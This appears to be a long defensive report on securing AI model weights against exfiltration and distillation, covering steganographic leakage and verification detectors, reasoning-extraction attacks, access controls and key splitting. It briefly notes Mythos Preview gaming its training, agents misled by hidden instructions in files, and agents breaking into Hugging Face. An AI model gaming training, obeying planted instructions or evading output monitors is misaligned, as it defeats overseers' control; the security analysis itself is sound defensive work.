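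The paper also claims that compression by a factor of 100 or more may be possible, because the weights of a larger model, Llama-3-70B, changed very little on average when compressed by a factor of 160. The researchers lacked the resources to test whether the compressed model still worked, so the figure is a conjecture. The exam also gives little evidence about the long, difficult tasks that make a checkpoint dangerous, and both tested models are tiny by current standards. Compression would help a thief less if the developer already stores its weights at four bits each, because a 1.15-bit copy is only about 3.5 times smaller than the existing file. A cautious developer would still plan for sixteenfold compression, which would cut the transfer time at 1 megabit a second from 185 days to under 12.

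Brown and colleagues estimate the time a theft would take, in days, as

T = (M × c) / (E × N × s).

M is the size of the model in bits and c is the fraction left after compression. E is the number of bits each account receives per day, N is the number of fake accounts, and s is the share of each answer that can hide stolen data. They assume a model of 1.8 trillion parameters, 200,000 fake accounts and a share of one tenth. An account that receives ten pages of text a day gets 240,000 bits, so the uncompressed theft takes

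28,800,000,000,000 / (240,000 × 200,000 × 0.1) = 6,000 days.

With 32-fold compression, more than any in the table, the theft takes about 188 days. If each account also receives one picture a day, it takes 118 days uncompressed and under four days compressed. With half an hour of video a day per account, even the uncompressed theft would take only about four hours. A developer whose most dangerous model produces only text can therefore set a far lower limit on outgoing data than one that sends video from the same servers.

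The paper also assumes a 0.1 per cent chance of detection each day, so the 188-day theft succeeds 83 per cent of the time and the 6,000-day one almost never does. At 1 per cent a day, the 188-day theft would succeed only 15 per cent of the time. The true rate is unknown, and it would presumably rise with the number of fake accounts. The formula ignores that effect, and it also leaves out the work of compressing the weights on the hacked servers, which the developer might notice.

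### Changing or marking the weights

Brown and colleagues tested three defences that alter the weights. One was extra training to make the weights harder to compress. Compression works partly by exploiting similarities between different parts of a model, so the researchers penalised those similarities while trying to preserve the model's performance. The results were noisy, and the weights became only 3 to 10 per cent harder to compress, which would add about a day to a 12-day theft.

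The second defence, which Buck Shlegeris proposed in 2023, keeps changing the weights without changing what the model does. Some parts of a model affect its output only through their product, so they can change as long as the product stays the same, just as 6 × 4 and 12 × 2 both make 24. If the developer keeps making such changes, pieces stolen on different days don't fit together. But a thief can convert the pieces to a common form. In a test on one layer of a small model, researchers recovered useful weights after a few dozen training steps. Recovering the whole model was much harder. The defence might slow a thief down, but a developer can't yet rely on it.

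The most promising of the three was a forensic watermark in the weights, with the same purpose as the hidden mark in Mistral's leaked model. The researchers put a 128-bit message in one layer, enough to record when and where the developer made the copy. Adding it took a tenth of a second on one chip. After brief further training on 1.2 million tokens, fewer than 3 per cent of the raw bits were wrong, and error correction restored the whole message.

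The researchers didn't test whether a thief could deliberately remove the mark, and compression to about one bit per weight might well damage it. The developer also needs access to the stolen weights to read the mark, and a state running them in secret would never provide that access.

### Data hidden in a model's answers

A developer can block file transfers from its servers, but it has to let the model's answers out because customers pay for them. An attacker who controls the server can therefore hide stolen data in these answers, a technique called steganography. At many points in a text, two words would work equally well, such as "big" and "large". If one stands for 0 and the other for 1, each choice transmits one bit of the stolen data. The answer looks normal to customers, but an accomplice who knows the code can read the hidden data.

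*Using an LLM perplexity filter to detect weight exfiltration* (Karvonen, 2024) suggests having a language model flag outgoing text that looks unusual. The filter wouldn't need to be perfect, because even at 1 GB of unfiltered text a day, moving 2 TB would take 2,000 days. It would catch crude attempts, such as long strings of numbers, but a careful attacker can disguise the weights as normal-looking text.

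In *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (2025), Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues instead check whether the model would really have chosen the words in its answers. A model uses random numbers to pick among likely words, and a computer generates those numbers from a starting value called a seed. Anyone with the same model, question and seed should get nearly the same answer. The developer logs all questions, answers and seeds, and a separate, trusted server recomputes a random sample. This takes less computation than writing the answers did, because the server already has the full text and can examine every token in one pass.

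The checker's tokens don't always match the server's, because chips round numbers slightly differently from one run to the next. When two tokens are almost tied, an honest server may pick one and the checker the other. In the experiments, this uncertainty affected about 2 per cent of tokens. An attacker who wants to stay hidden can send data only by choosing among tokens the checker would accept. If it would accept k different tokens at some point in the text, the choice can carry at most log₂ k bits, which is zero for one token and one bit for two.

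The paper reports tests on four open models of 3 to 30 billion parameters, using prompts from real chatbot conversations. For the largest, Qwen3-30B-A3B, an attacker could use less than 0.5 per cent of the answers' capacity to smuggle out data, which slows a theft more than 200 times. In the paper's example, stealing a 1 TB model would take more than 200 days instead of about one. An attacker who first compressed the model sixteenfold would need only about 13 days. The paper gives the false-alarm rate as 1 per cent in one place and 0.01 per cent in another, a hundredfold difference in the number of false alarms staff would have to review.

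The method depends on an honest checking server, unaltered logs and a sample the attacker can't predict. It also assumes the attacker has no other way to signal, such as the timing of messages. It detects hidden data but doesn't block it, so the developer still has to respond, for example by holding back an answer that fails the check and generating a new one.

Rinberg and colleagues left developers to decide when their 2025 detector should raise an alarm. Ortega-Fernandez, Kowalczyk and Warr (2026), in *Anytime-valid detection of LLM weight exfiltration*, tested the simplest rule, which is to raise it at the first token the detector classes as dangerous. The alarm went off for nearly every series of honest answers and missed every attack by someone who couldn't see the seed. This is a failure of one way to use the detector.

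Ortega-Fernandez and colleagues instead add up weak evidence over many answers. Their test works like a series of fair bets. Suppose 10 per cent of honest answers contain a certain kind of mismatch. The test starts with a score of 1, multiplies it by 2.8 after an answer with such a mismatch and by 0.8 after one without. Honest traffic leaves the score unchanged on average, since

0.1 × 2.8 + 0.9 × 0.8 = 1.

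If an attack raises the share of mismatched answers to half, the score typically passes the alarm level of 200 after about 13 answers. The real test averages seven such scores and adjusts the bets as it goes. It keeps the chance of ever raising a false alarm below 1 per cent, as long as the users' questions, the model and the hardware stay as they were when the developer measured normal behaviour.

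In trials on four open models, the test caught every attack by someone who couldn't see the seed, typically after 6 to 14 answers, and raised no false alarms. When attackers knew the seed and hid their changes in near-ties, the test always caught them on Qwen3-32B at 0.026 bits per token, but never within 250 answers on Qwen3-30B-A3B, even at 0.030 bits. Verification can therefore make bulk theft very slow, since moving 2 TB of weights at 0.030 bits per token would take more than 500 trillion tokens of output. But an attacker could still leak a small secret, such as a 256-bit encryption key, in about 8,400 tokens, or a few long answers.

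### Routes that avoid the limit

An egress limit doesn't stop someone from carrying a disk out of the building. A pocket-sized drive can hold 2 TB, as much data as a connection running at 185 megabits a second sends in a day. Greenblatt suggested a data centre with a single entrance, searches of everyone who leaves, and maintenance staff who work in groups of five and watch one another. He conceded that scanners could miss storage devices that contain no metal.

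Thieves could also take a whole server, and then only encryption and the locks on the hardware would protect the weights. Rinberg speculated that if a hostile state seized a data centre, a low cap on outgoing data might give the owner time to recover it before the weights were sent out over the network. He doubted this, because the state might open the machines and extract the weights directly.

A second site with weaker limits is probably a more common problem. If the main data centre allows 1 megabit a second but a backup site allows 1 gigabit, a thief can copy the weights from the backup site in 4.4 hours. Strict limits can create such weak points, because the developer's own transfer to another data centre would take 185 days at 1 megabit a second. Staff therefore have to carry encrypted disks or open a faster link, and both need protection.

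Small artefacts can be stolen through normal outgoing traffic. Rinberg considered a team that runs a public model with a private LoRA adapter of 10 to 200 MB. The team's normal outgoing traffic of about 0.7 GB a day could carry the adapter out in between 20 minutes and 8 hours.

An intruder may not need to move the weights. Someone who controls the servers could run the model there, without the usual monitoring, and take only the results, such as code for a cyberattack. Greenblatt thought this was considerably less bad than a full theft but could still cause huge problems. The developer can at least stop the misuse by removing the intruder.

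## Copying a model's abilities by querying it

A rival can copy some of a model's abilities without access to its weights by training another model on its outputs, a method called distillation. Encrypted storage and limits on outgoing data do little to prevent this, because the outputs are what the developer sells.

### How distillation works

Engineers call the stronger model the teacher and the model in training the student. The copier collects a large number of questions, for instance about programming, and sends them to the teacher through customer accounts. It saves each question with its answer, a pair known as an exchange, and throws away refusals, errors and duplicates. It then trains the student to predict the teacher's text one token at a time. For each token the training program calculates

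loss = −ln p,

where p is the probability that the student gave to the token the teacher actually wrote. If p is 0.2, the loss is about 1.61. Training adjusts the student's weights to lower the average loss, and by the time p reaches 0.5 the loss has fallen to 0.69. With enough text, the student starts to answer new questions much as the teacher would.

A copier can also use the queried model to grade answers. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) describes accounts that had Claude score answers against a list of criteria. A copier can use such scores to train a student model by reinforcement learning, in which the student tries many answers and training favours the ones that score well.

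Training a student model on a teacher model's answers produces a different model, with its own architecture and weights. The student usually remains weaker than the teacher and does best on the kinds of questions the copier asked. The copier also needs a good model to start with and the chips to train it, so the method suits a rival AI company much better than a criminal gang.

Distillation can copy only the abilities that show up in a model's answers to customers. Outsiders can't send questions to a helpful-only version that a developer keeps for its own tests. Anthropic reported in September that it had seen no distillation attempts against its restricted models, Mythos Preview and Mythos 5. Someone who wants the abilities a developer withholds would still have to steal the checkpoint or get into a restricted account.

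### Recovering one layer of the weights

In 2024 a team did obtain some real weights through a public interface. Carlini, Paleka and colleagues, in *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model*, recovered the last layer of two small OpenAI models, ada and babbage, for under $20. The last layer turns a short internal list of numbers, x, into a score for every token the model knows:

scores = W × x.

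In babbage, x has 2,048 numbers and there are about 50,000 tokens, so W holds roughly 100 million weights. Each list of about 50,000 scores is a mixture of W's 2,048 columns. The team found the length of x by collecting more than 2,048 lists and counting how many were independent. The same lists gave them W, except for an unknown mixing of its columns.

The team also found the length of x in the larger GPT-3.5 Turbo and estimated that recovering its last layer would cost under $2,000. The attack relied on interfaces that reported some token scores and let customers adjust them. OpenAI and Google then changed their interfaces to block the attack or make it more expensive. The last layer can't work as a model by itself, and the method didn't recover the layers beneath it.

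### The campaigns alleged in 2026

In February 2026 OpenAI told a US House committee that DeepSeek employees had found ways around its access restrictions to harvest answers, according to Just Security, an American law and policy journal. Anthropic published its own accusations the same month, attributing over 16 million exchanges through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax. Anthropic's September report covered seven Chinese companies and gave totals for five.

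| Company accused by Anthropic | Period | Exchanges | Average per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| MiniMax | Reported in February | Over 13 million | Not given |
| Moonshot | Reported in February | Over 3.4 million | Not given |
| DeepSeek | Reported in February | Over 150,000 | Not given |
| Alibaba | May to July | Over 151 million | 1.6 million |
| Moonshot | May to July | Over 23 million | 250,000 |
| DeepSeek | 14 days in July | Over 12.1 million | 860,000 |
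| Zhipu (Z.ai) | 17 days in June and July | Over 3.4 million | 200,000 |
| Xiaomi | 20 days in March and April | Over 400,000 | 20,000 |

These totals are a poor measure of how much each company learned. Zhipu, for example, used most of its exchanges to have Claude clean up reasoning the company had already collected.

Anthropic doesn't sell access in China, and says the companies went through resellers, who open thousands of accounts with false identities, stolen payment cards and stolen keys. At its peak, the Alibaba operation ran nearly 3 million exchanges a day through more than 3,500 accounts. That is about 850 a day per account, or one every 100 seconds around the clock, which is too many for a person but normal for a company's software.

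Some of the alleged methods also exposed data from the accused companies' own customers. According to Anthropic, Moonshot and DeepSeek secretly passed customers' requests to Claude, showed the customers Claude's answers and saved some of the exchanges for training. One request relayed from DeepSeek contained working credentials for a Russian government database. SenseTime allegedly bought transcripts from data vendors, and MiniMax ran a reselling service through a shell company.

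OpenAI made a separate accusation on 30 September. Its *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign* dates the earliest activity to the first week of July. On 24 and 25 July, OpenAI saw more than 4,000 users send 16,000 requests that fitted an extraction pattern. It later linked more than 15,000 users to similar activity and said it had stopped them all by 28 July, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI says it disrupted large-scale effort to copy its AI model capabilities*. OpenAI attributed a core group to people associated with Moonshot, but it couldn't tell whether everyone involved worked for the same organisation.

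The US government had already sided with the companies. In an April memo, the White House accused actors, most of them based in China, of campaigns to copy American models, according to Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026). On 8 September the National Security Agency (NSA), the FBI and the cybersecurity agency CISA jointly warned that DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai had extracted billions of tokens from Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok since at least late 2024, MeriTalk reported. Defense One's *China is trying to steal US AI models' secrets, intel agencies warn* (2026) adds that the agencies thought the Chinese government probably knew about the extraction.

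Five of the six companies in the warning also appear in Anthropic's September report. StepFun appears only in the warning, and Xiaomi and SenseTime only in the report. The agencies went further than Anthropic by calling distillation the core of these companies' development strategy, according to the cybersecurity news site CyberScoop. Token counts can't establish that, because they don't show how good the models would have been without the data.

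### Denials and unchecked claims

Moonshot denied in July that it had made its Kimi K3 model by distillation, according to Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI says actors linked to China-based Moonshot AI spearheaded a campaign*. The denial came before the September reports, so it doesn't address their details. Z.ai did not immediately respond when Reuters asked about Anthropic's claims in October. Public replies from the other companies are scarce.

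Anthropic says it identified the companies from network addresses, data attached to the requests and, in some cases, what industry partners observed. It says some of Moonshot's requests carried details that matched the public profiles of its senior staff. MiniMax's traffic matched its public product plans, and nearly half of that traffic moved to a new Anthropic model within 24 hours of its release. This evidence would be strong if outsiders could examine it, but none appear to have checked the logs, the counts or the attributions. Johnson (2026) noted in *OpenAI reveals ‘novel’ encryption bypass used in distillation attack* that OpenAI also offered no hard evidence for naming Moonshot.

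A newer accusation has weaker evidence. In October The Information reported that DeepSeek and Moonshot had relied heavily on GPT-6 Astra's outputs to train their latest models. IBTimes UK's *DeepSeek and Moonshot AI Accused of Copying GPT-6 Astra Capabilities* notes that the story relies largely on anonymous sources, and that similar outputs alone don't prove one model learned from another.

Outsiders have confirmed one important part of the story, which is that the alleged technique for extracting hidden reasoning worked.

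### Why reasoning is worth more than answers

Many current models write out their reasoning before they answer. If the answer to a hard mathematics problem is 42, a student model trained on the answer alone gets one or two tokens to learn from, and they don't show how to solve the problem. The teacher's reasoning may run to thousands of tokens and include the choice of method, the intermediate steps and a mistake that the teacher corrected. Training on this reasoning teaches the student each step, and many of those steps also help with other problems.

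Developers therefore usually show customers only a summary of the model's reasoning. But the model needs its earlier reasoning to continue a conversation, so OpenAI encrypts it and gives the customer's software the encrypted block to send back with the next request. Anthropic uses a similar reference, called a thinking signature. In the alleged campaigns, operators put this material into a new conversation and asked the model to turn it back into readable text. They didn't have to break the encryption, because the provider's system could read the block.

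Independent researchers tested this weakness in early July on systems from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, according to Tom's Hardware. They gave a strong model's encrypted reasoning to a weaker model from the same company, and the weaker model wrote it out in plain text. After the companies acknowledged the researchers' report, the same attacks no longer worked. OpenAI confirmed the weakness but gave no figure for how often the July operators had succeeded.

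Hiding a model's reasoning completely would make copying harder, but any customer who gets useful answers would still get usable training data. *How to Steal Reasoning Without Reasoning Traces* (2026) reports experiments with models that reconstruct plausible reasoning from the question, the answer and any summary of the reasoning. Student models trained on these reconstructions did better at mathematics, science and coding than those trained on answers and summaries. The reconstructions overlapped heavily with the real reasoning where the researchers could compare the two.

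### Account checks, classifiers and protected reasoning

A single query from someone copying a model can look harmless. Anthropic's example is a prompt asking for expert data analysis with complete reasoning, which many honest customers might write. It becomes suspicious when tens of thousands of variations arrive from hundreds of coordinated accounts. Developers therefore compare payment methods, timing and wording across accounts. Because resellers quickly replace individual accounts, Anthropic tries to trace a network to the organisation behind it before acting. It can also require customers it suspects to prove their identity.

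Classifiers screen the requests themselves. Anthropic's two-stage system looks for attempts to extract a model's reasoning. The company puts its false-positive rate below 0.1 per cent, according to The Straits Times' *New safeguards sharply reduce AI distillation attacks*, but up to 1,000 of every million honest requests could still fail. Since 24 September Anthropic has also charged for some blocked requests, which makes repeated probing expensive but will annoy honest customers who are blocked by mistake.

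KultureGeek's *Anthropic dit avoir réduit de 90 à 99 % les attaques* describes the newest measures, which restrict how a model's reasoning can be extracted and reused. On Fable 5.1 and Opus 5.5, accounts created since 31 August can't edit certain earlier parts of a conversation, which is a common way to make a model reveal its reasoning. Older models with weaker protection can no longer read the reasoning of newer ones. With Sonnet 5.5, only the organisation that made a request can use the reasoning it produced. OpenAI similarly stopped people from replaying another user's encrypted reasoning.

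In *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (12 October 2026), Anthropic claimed, based on early evidence, that its new methods had cut the data harvested by distillers by around 90 to 99 per cent. It also said it had banned tens of thousands of accounts, often within two hours of a campaign starting. Nobody has independently audited these results. They cover only Anthropic's platform and presumably omit any extraction method that its monitoring misses.

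Even a 90 per cent cut could leave a lot of data. Alibaba's 151 million exchanges would fall to about 15 million, nearly as many as the three companies' campaigns in the February account combined. The comparison is rough because Anthropic measures the reduction in reasoning tokens rather than exchanges.

Copiers can also move to another provider. Anthropic says Zhipu gave up trying to copy Fable's cyber abilities because of the model's safeguards, then switched to another American company's leading model and used the older Claude Opus 4.6 mainly to grade that model's answers. IBTimes UK cites sources who described the Astra campaign as a similar move, made after Anthropic tightened its controls. When one developer blocks copying, some of it may therefore shift to competitors' models.

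### Theft or a breach of terms

Anthropic says developers routinely distil their own models into smaller, cheaper ones, and the three American agencies accept that distillation is legitimate. Fortune (2026) covered the February accusations partly as a question of where standard industry practice begins.

LawAI, a research institute on law and AI, argues that "theft" is the wrong word for distillation, because the distiller doesn't break into the developer's systems or see the model's inner workings. Copyright doesn't help the developer much, since distillation can't copy the parts it might protect, such as software code. LawAI also warns against using copyright to create a hidden property right in a model's answers. On this view, the main wrong is breach of contract. OpenAI's terms, for example, generally forbid customers from using its outputs to develop competing models.

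Developers and the security agencies reply that the campaigns involved much more than breaking the terms of service. Paying with a stolen card or using a stolen access key is fraud, whatever the buyer does with the answers. Recovering encrypted reasoning is closer to theft than collecting ordinary answers, because the developer took steps to keep the reasoning secret. It is less clear whether a court would treat that reasoning as a trade secret, since the developer's own model outputs it.

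LawAI has the better argument about ordinary answers, and calling all distillation "model theft" confuses it with taking a checkpoint. A developer can stop a distillation campaign by banning accounts and fixing the interface, but these measures can't stop someone from using stolen weights.

### Whether dangerous abilities and safeguards carry over

A copier who asks only about programming might still end up with a model that is better at biology, because general reasoning helps with almost any task. Anthropic says its own research found that a model distilled from a frontier model could help achieve dangerous biological or cyber capabilities even when the exchanges used to train it contained little about those subjects. The claim is plausible, but Anthropic's September report gives no scores for it, and no outsider has checked it. A convincing test would train two copies of the same model,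 one with the frontier model's transcripts and one without, and compare them on dangerous tasks.

A US government centre assessed GLM-5.3, the open model behind the Firefox attacks, as the most cyber-capable open-weight model to date, according to The Tribune's *Anthropic strengthens defences against distillation attacks against Claude*. Anthropic says Zhipu distilled cyber abilities from American models before releasing it. Zhipu also built its own hacking challenges from public data, so outsiders can't tell from the assessment of the finished model how much each contributed.

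The student can't learn safeguards that run on the teacher's servers, such as classifiers. Refusals could carry over if the training data included them, but a copier has a strong reason to filter them out. In February Anthropic wrote that distilled models were unlikely to keep the original safeguards, and by September it stated that the safeguards do not transfer. The student's developer can add its own refusals, but those of an open model such as DeepSeek V4-Pro are easy to overcome.

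## Restricting who and what can reach the weights

Customers need only a model's answers, but the people and programs that train, test and run the model need closer access. The developer can limit how many of them reach the weights and what each can do with them. Done well, these limits prevent a thief from copying a checkpoint with only one stolen password or one bribed employee.

### One request from start to finish

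A researcher who wants to see how a helpful-only checkpoint answers 5,000 chemistry questions needs the answers but doesn't need the checkpoint file.

A user first proves her identity with a password and a hardware key, a small device that stores a secret and never reveals it. The login page sends the device a random challenge, and the device signs it together with the page's web address. A fake login page has a different address, so any signature it collects won't work on the real one. Codes from a text message or an app lack this protection, so a caller can talk someone into giving them away. An attacker got past an app of this kind at Uber in 2022, and RAND cites a criminal service that reportedly defeats such checks for $400 a month. From SL2 upwards, RAND's benchmarks require the hardware key for every sensitive action, or for any action taken more than about a minute after the last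 check.

A thief who has only a researcher's password can't gain access if requests must also be signed with her hardware key. But if the thief has taken over her laptop, malware can wait until she touches the key and then send its own request in her name. Most hardware keys have no screen, so she can't see what she is signing. These forged requests do little harm if a request alone doesn't grant access.

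The person requesting access specifies the checkpoint, the program she wants to run, how long it needs and what it will return. A colleague reads the request and approves it with his own key on his own laptop, and the system logs both names. A thief who had stolen only the colleague's credentials would still need someone else to make the request.

A thief with both the requester's and the approver's accounts could file and approve a request within seconds. RAND's SL4 therefore adds a wait of at least 24 hours for changes to the code that guards the weights, so that an attacker who controls several employees' devices can't push a change through overnight. A day's wait would be too long for routine experiments, but it would suit a request to copy a whole checkpoint.

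Two-party authorisation fails if someone can go around it. RAND warns about override functions and other ways to open the same files directly. It also depends on the approver reading each request. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes human reviewers who dismissed some automated warnings about flawed training tasks as false alarms, so the tasks stayed in use longer than they should have. Those reviewers weren't guarding weights, but someone who approves dozens of routine requests a day could easily become as careless.

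After the approval, the system issues the researcher's job a credential that allows one program to query one checkpoint from one machine until, say, four o'clock. A thief who copied it would also need control of that machine, and could query the checkpoint only until the credential expired. By comparison, the thieves who stole METR's key used it for three weeks.

The job sends its prompts to a service that runs the model and returns text. The service has to read the weights, but it has no command for sending them to anyone. A thief who gains this access can spend a few hours querying a model that doesn't refuse requests. That could do real harm, but the thief doesn't get a copy of the weights, and the developer can end the access.

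The service's credential is the most valuable in this chain because it opens the weights file. A developer can add protection by releasing the decryption key only to hardware that proves which code it is running.

### Interfaces that return results without the file

Access to a model is easiest to restrict when people only need it to answer questions. Researchers also train models and study their internals, and a carelessly designed interface for that work can leak all the weights. A function that returns a single weight can be called for every weight in turn. RAND gives a less obvious example, a function that runs the model with any measure of error an engineer chooses and reports the result. The engineer could define the error as the value of the first weight, then the second, and so on.

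RAND suggests three kinds of interface for SL3.

| Interface | What staff can do | What stops them copying the weights |
|---|---|---|
| Approved functions | Ask questions or fine-tune the model | The security team has checked that each function is hard to abuse |
| Capped output | Run any code on a protected server | Only a small amount of data can leave |
| Isolated room | Run any code and see unlimited output | The machines have no outside connection, and nobody may carry storage devices in or out |

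For fine-tuning (further training of a finished model), RAND proposes two approved functions, neither of which returns any weights. The first runs an input through the model and returns the numbers from its last layer. The second takes the corrections the researcher wants at the last layer, works backwards through the model and returns the matching corrections for the input.

The capped server allows much more freedom, and its safety depends on the size of the cap. RAND suggests a yearly total of less than 1 per cent of the size of the weights, which is 10 GB for a 1 TB model. It also suggests giving each approved researcher 1 GB a month, for up to 50 accounts. These examples conflict, because 50 full quotas come to 600 GB a year.

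A developer needs to cap the total data leaving its systems as well as the amount each person can send out, because an attacker may control several accounts. A trillion-parameter model compressed to half a byte per weight takes up 500 GB. One dishonest researcher limited to 1 GB a month would need about 42 years to take it out. A hacker who controlled 50 such accounts would need ten months, or two and a half if the original weights could be compressed sixteenfold, to 125 GB. RAND advises setting the total cap as if the weights were at least ten times smaller than they are, partly because a quarter of some models might be enough to provide dangerous abilities.

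The isolated room suits work that needs complete freedom. It relies on people being unable to carry much data in their heads or on paper. It also costs more and is harder to expand.

### Separate credentials for people, jobs and AI agents

For people, credential isolation means that the account a researcher uses for email and documents can't open the weight store, and that the researcher has no permanent access to it. An employee's home computer is often the weakest machine involved. At the password manager company LastPass, attackers broke into an employee's home computer and went on to take a corporate vault.

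Anthropic says it has reduced the number of people and automated accounts with standing access to systems that hold weights or customer data, but it gives no figures.

Automated jobs need the same treatment, and developers can easily overlook them because no person logs in. A training job has to read its last checkpoint and write the next one, but it doesn't need to read or even list other teams' checkpoints. A backup job can write to the backup store without being able to read from it. If 100 jobs share one account, a thief who takes over the least important job gets the access of all 100, and the logs won't show which one the thief used. Anthropic now requires its internal services to verify each other's identity before they communicate, and says it has retired some shared services.

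AI agents, which are models that carry out tasks by running programs, complicate access control further. They often run with the permissions of the employee who started them. Hidden instructions in a file can mislead an agent, and it may use any credential it finds to finish its task. It also works much faster than a person, so a mistake can spread before anyone notices. Each agent therefore needs its own identity with fewer permissions than its user, and any agents it starts should get no more permissions than it has.

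Ideally the agent never holds a credential. Anthropic asks outside organisations that test its models without the usual cyber safeguards to keep access keys outside the test environment. A small program at the boundary can add the key to each permitted request, so an agent that searches its environment finds no key to steal. According to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), the company also restricts each model's privileges, isolates its work from the underlying computer and cuts whole research clusters off from the internet. It also has teams of its strongest models try to break out.

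An AI agent makes a poor second approver. If the requester and the approver are copies of the same model, text that misleads one will probably mislead the other. At least one of the two should be a person when the request is for access to weights.

### Keys in shared code, test systems and vendor accounts

This separation achieves little if somebody has left a powerful key where others can find it. Programmers sometimes paste a key into their code to get it working. Everyone who can read the code then has the key, and deleting the line doesn't help much because shared code usually comes with its full history. RAND's examples include a scan of every package on PyPI, a public library of Python code, which found 57 working keys for Amazon's cloud service.

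Test systems are another common place for attackers to find keys. Developers tend to protect these systems lightly because they hold nothing valuable, but then give them real keys so that the tests will run. An attacker who breaks in can use those keys on the real system.

A vendor account can expose a key even when the developer's own systems are secure, as the unauthorised use of Claude Mythos Preview through contractors suggests. One example is Slack, which thezvi says both OpenAI and Anthropic mainly rely on for chat. A key pasted into a Slack message could be stolen through Slack itself or through any program connected to it.

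The AI agents that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 collected cloud and cluster credentials and moved into several internal clusters over a weekend, according to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026). The company revoked and replaced those credentials and began replacing others as a precaution. If each credential had worked for only one job on one machine, the agents would probably have needed a new way into each cluster.

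Developers can scan their code for keys before sharing it, and must replace any they find, since somebody may already have copied them. Short-lived credentials also reduce the problem, because a one-hour credential that a thief finds in month-old code has already expired.

### How many people should have access

Sella Nevo's arithmetic, which showed how the risk of a leak grows with the number of people, can also show how much a two-person rule helps. Suppose each person with access has a 0.5 per cent chance of being recruited, and that the chances are independent. With n people, the chance that at least one is recruited is

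1 − 0.995^n.

A rule that needs two people fails only if at least two are recruited. The chance of that is

1 − 0.995^n − n × 0.005 × 0.995^(n−1).

| People with access | At least one recruited | At least two recruited |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 99% | 96% |
| 100 | 39% | 9% |
| 50 | 22% | 2.6% |
| 20 | 10% | 0.4% |

Two-party authorisation barely helps if any two of 1,000 people can approve a copy. With 50 people it cuts the risk from 22 to 2.6 per cent, so the rule works best with a short access list. Having the system pick the approver at random also helps. A recruited researcher with one accomplice among 49 colleagues would then have about a 2 per cent chance per request of getting the accomplice, and every failed attempt would show an honest colleague a suspicious request.

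The 0.5 per cent is invented, and the two-person figures are too low because they wrongly assume independence. A state that wants a checkpoint will approach several people, and it may know that it needs two. RAND describes states that train candidates before they apply for jobs. Since many companies look for similar qualities, a state can train several people at once, and a weakness in the screening that admits one could admit the others. A recruited employee can also recommend friends for jobs or draw in a colleague. RAND describes recruiters who ask for a small favour, such as copying one file, and then threaten to report the person who did it.

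Suppose there is a 10 per cent chance that a state targets the company, in which case each of 50 people has a 5 per cent chance of being recruited. If no state targets the company, nobody is recruited. Each person's overall risk is then 0.5 per cent. Compared with 50 independent risks of the same size, the chance of at least one recruit is lower (9 per cent instead of 22), but the chance of at least two is higher (7 per cent instead of 2.6). For the same reason, two approvers who report to the same manager or are close friends offer less protection than two from separate teams.

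RAND's SL3 limits allow up to 100 people to run their own code behind an output cap, up to 50 to work in an isolated room with direct access, and up to 20 to make copies. The experts disagreed sharply about how many people should have access. Some insisted that weights can't be secured unless the list shrinks to the low tens, while others thought so large a cut unnecessary, infeasible or unjustified. The arithmetic supports the first group if everyone on the list can copy the file. It is much weaker evidence about people who can only use a well-built interface, because recruiting one of them doesn't give a thief the weights.

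### Splitting a key among several people

If software enforces an approval rule, whoever administers the software may be able to change the rule. Encrypting a checkpoint and splitting the key among several people avoids this problem, because the whole key doesn't exist anywhere until enough of them combine their shares.

The cryptographer Adi Shamir published a way to do this in 1979. Suppose any three of five holders should be able to recover a key, and the key is the number 7. The developer picks two random numbers, here 3 and 2, and builds the curve

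f(x) = 7 + 3x + 2x².

The five holders receive the curve's values at x = 1 to 5, which are 12, 21, 34, 51 and 72. The developer then destroys the formula. Three points fix a curve of this type, so any three holders can work out its value at x = 0, which is the key. For the first three holders the calculation is

3 × 12 − 3 × 21 + 34 = 7.

Two holders can't recover the key, because countless curves pass through their two points, each with a different value at zero. Real systems use far larger numbers and arithmetic based on remainders, so that two shares reveal nothing about the key.

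Requiring three of the five shares balances the risk of theft against the risk of losing the key. If each holder independently has a 0.5 per cent chance of being recruited, the chance that at least three are is about one in 800,000, though a determined state would again have better odds. If each holder has a 5 per cent chance of losing their share, the chance of losing the key is about 0.1 per cent, compared with 23 per cent if all five shares were needed.

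Splitting a key suits rare actions, such as restoring a backup or opening a checkpoint that almost nobody uses, but not a server that has to restart in the middle of the night. The holders need to keep their shares in separate places, since five shares in one password manager are as easy to steal as one key. The key is most exposed when the holders combine their shares, because whoever controls the machine they use can copy it. More elaborate methods let each holder do part of the decryption separately, so the whole key never appears on any machine.

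Splitting the key also makes SL5's ban on recovery systems for lost keys easier to tolerate, because the developer can lose two of the five shares and still open the file.

### Stricter handling for dangerous checkpoints

These measures are too expensive to apply to every file, so the developer has to decide which checkpoints need them. Anthropic's February 2026 *Risk Report* placed models under two levels of protection. Controls against weight theft appear in its summary of the higher level, which covered Claude Opus 4.6, but not in its summary of the lower one, which covered Claude Sonnet 4. The report also assessed a version of Opus 4.6 that refused less often separately from the standard one, and developers ought to decide on theft controls for each version separately too.

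A dangerous checkpoint should be kept in a separate store with its own machines, keys and administrators. Staff who browse the ordinary store shouldn't see the checkpoint's name. RAND suggests carrying results out of an SL5 store on discs that hold no more than 1% of the model's size, which means 20 GB or less for 2 TB of weights. RAND also suggests putting a fake checkpoint on a poorly protected server and raising an alarm if anyone opens it, though many experts think such decoys don't work.

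Each extra copy gives a thief another target. RAND's rule for SL3 bars staff from making copies on their own. Several people, including a senior executive such as the head of security, must approve each new full copy, and they set the number of copies in advance. Some dangerous checkpoints may not need a backup. If a developer can recreate a helpful-only version with a few days' training, losing it does much less harm than having it stolen.

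Giving each checkpoint an expiry date means somebody has to decide whether it is still needed. Access should end on that date, and the owner can then renew the checkpoint with a written reason or send it for destruction. Very short expiry periods would be a mistake, because old checkpoints are sometimes useful for safety. In February 2026, Anthropic noticed that Mythos Preview was learning to game its training, went back three days to a checkpoint from before the problem, and resumed training from there.

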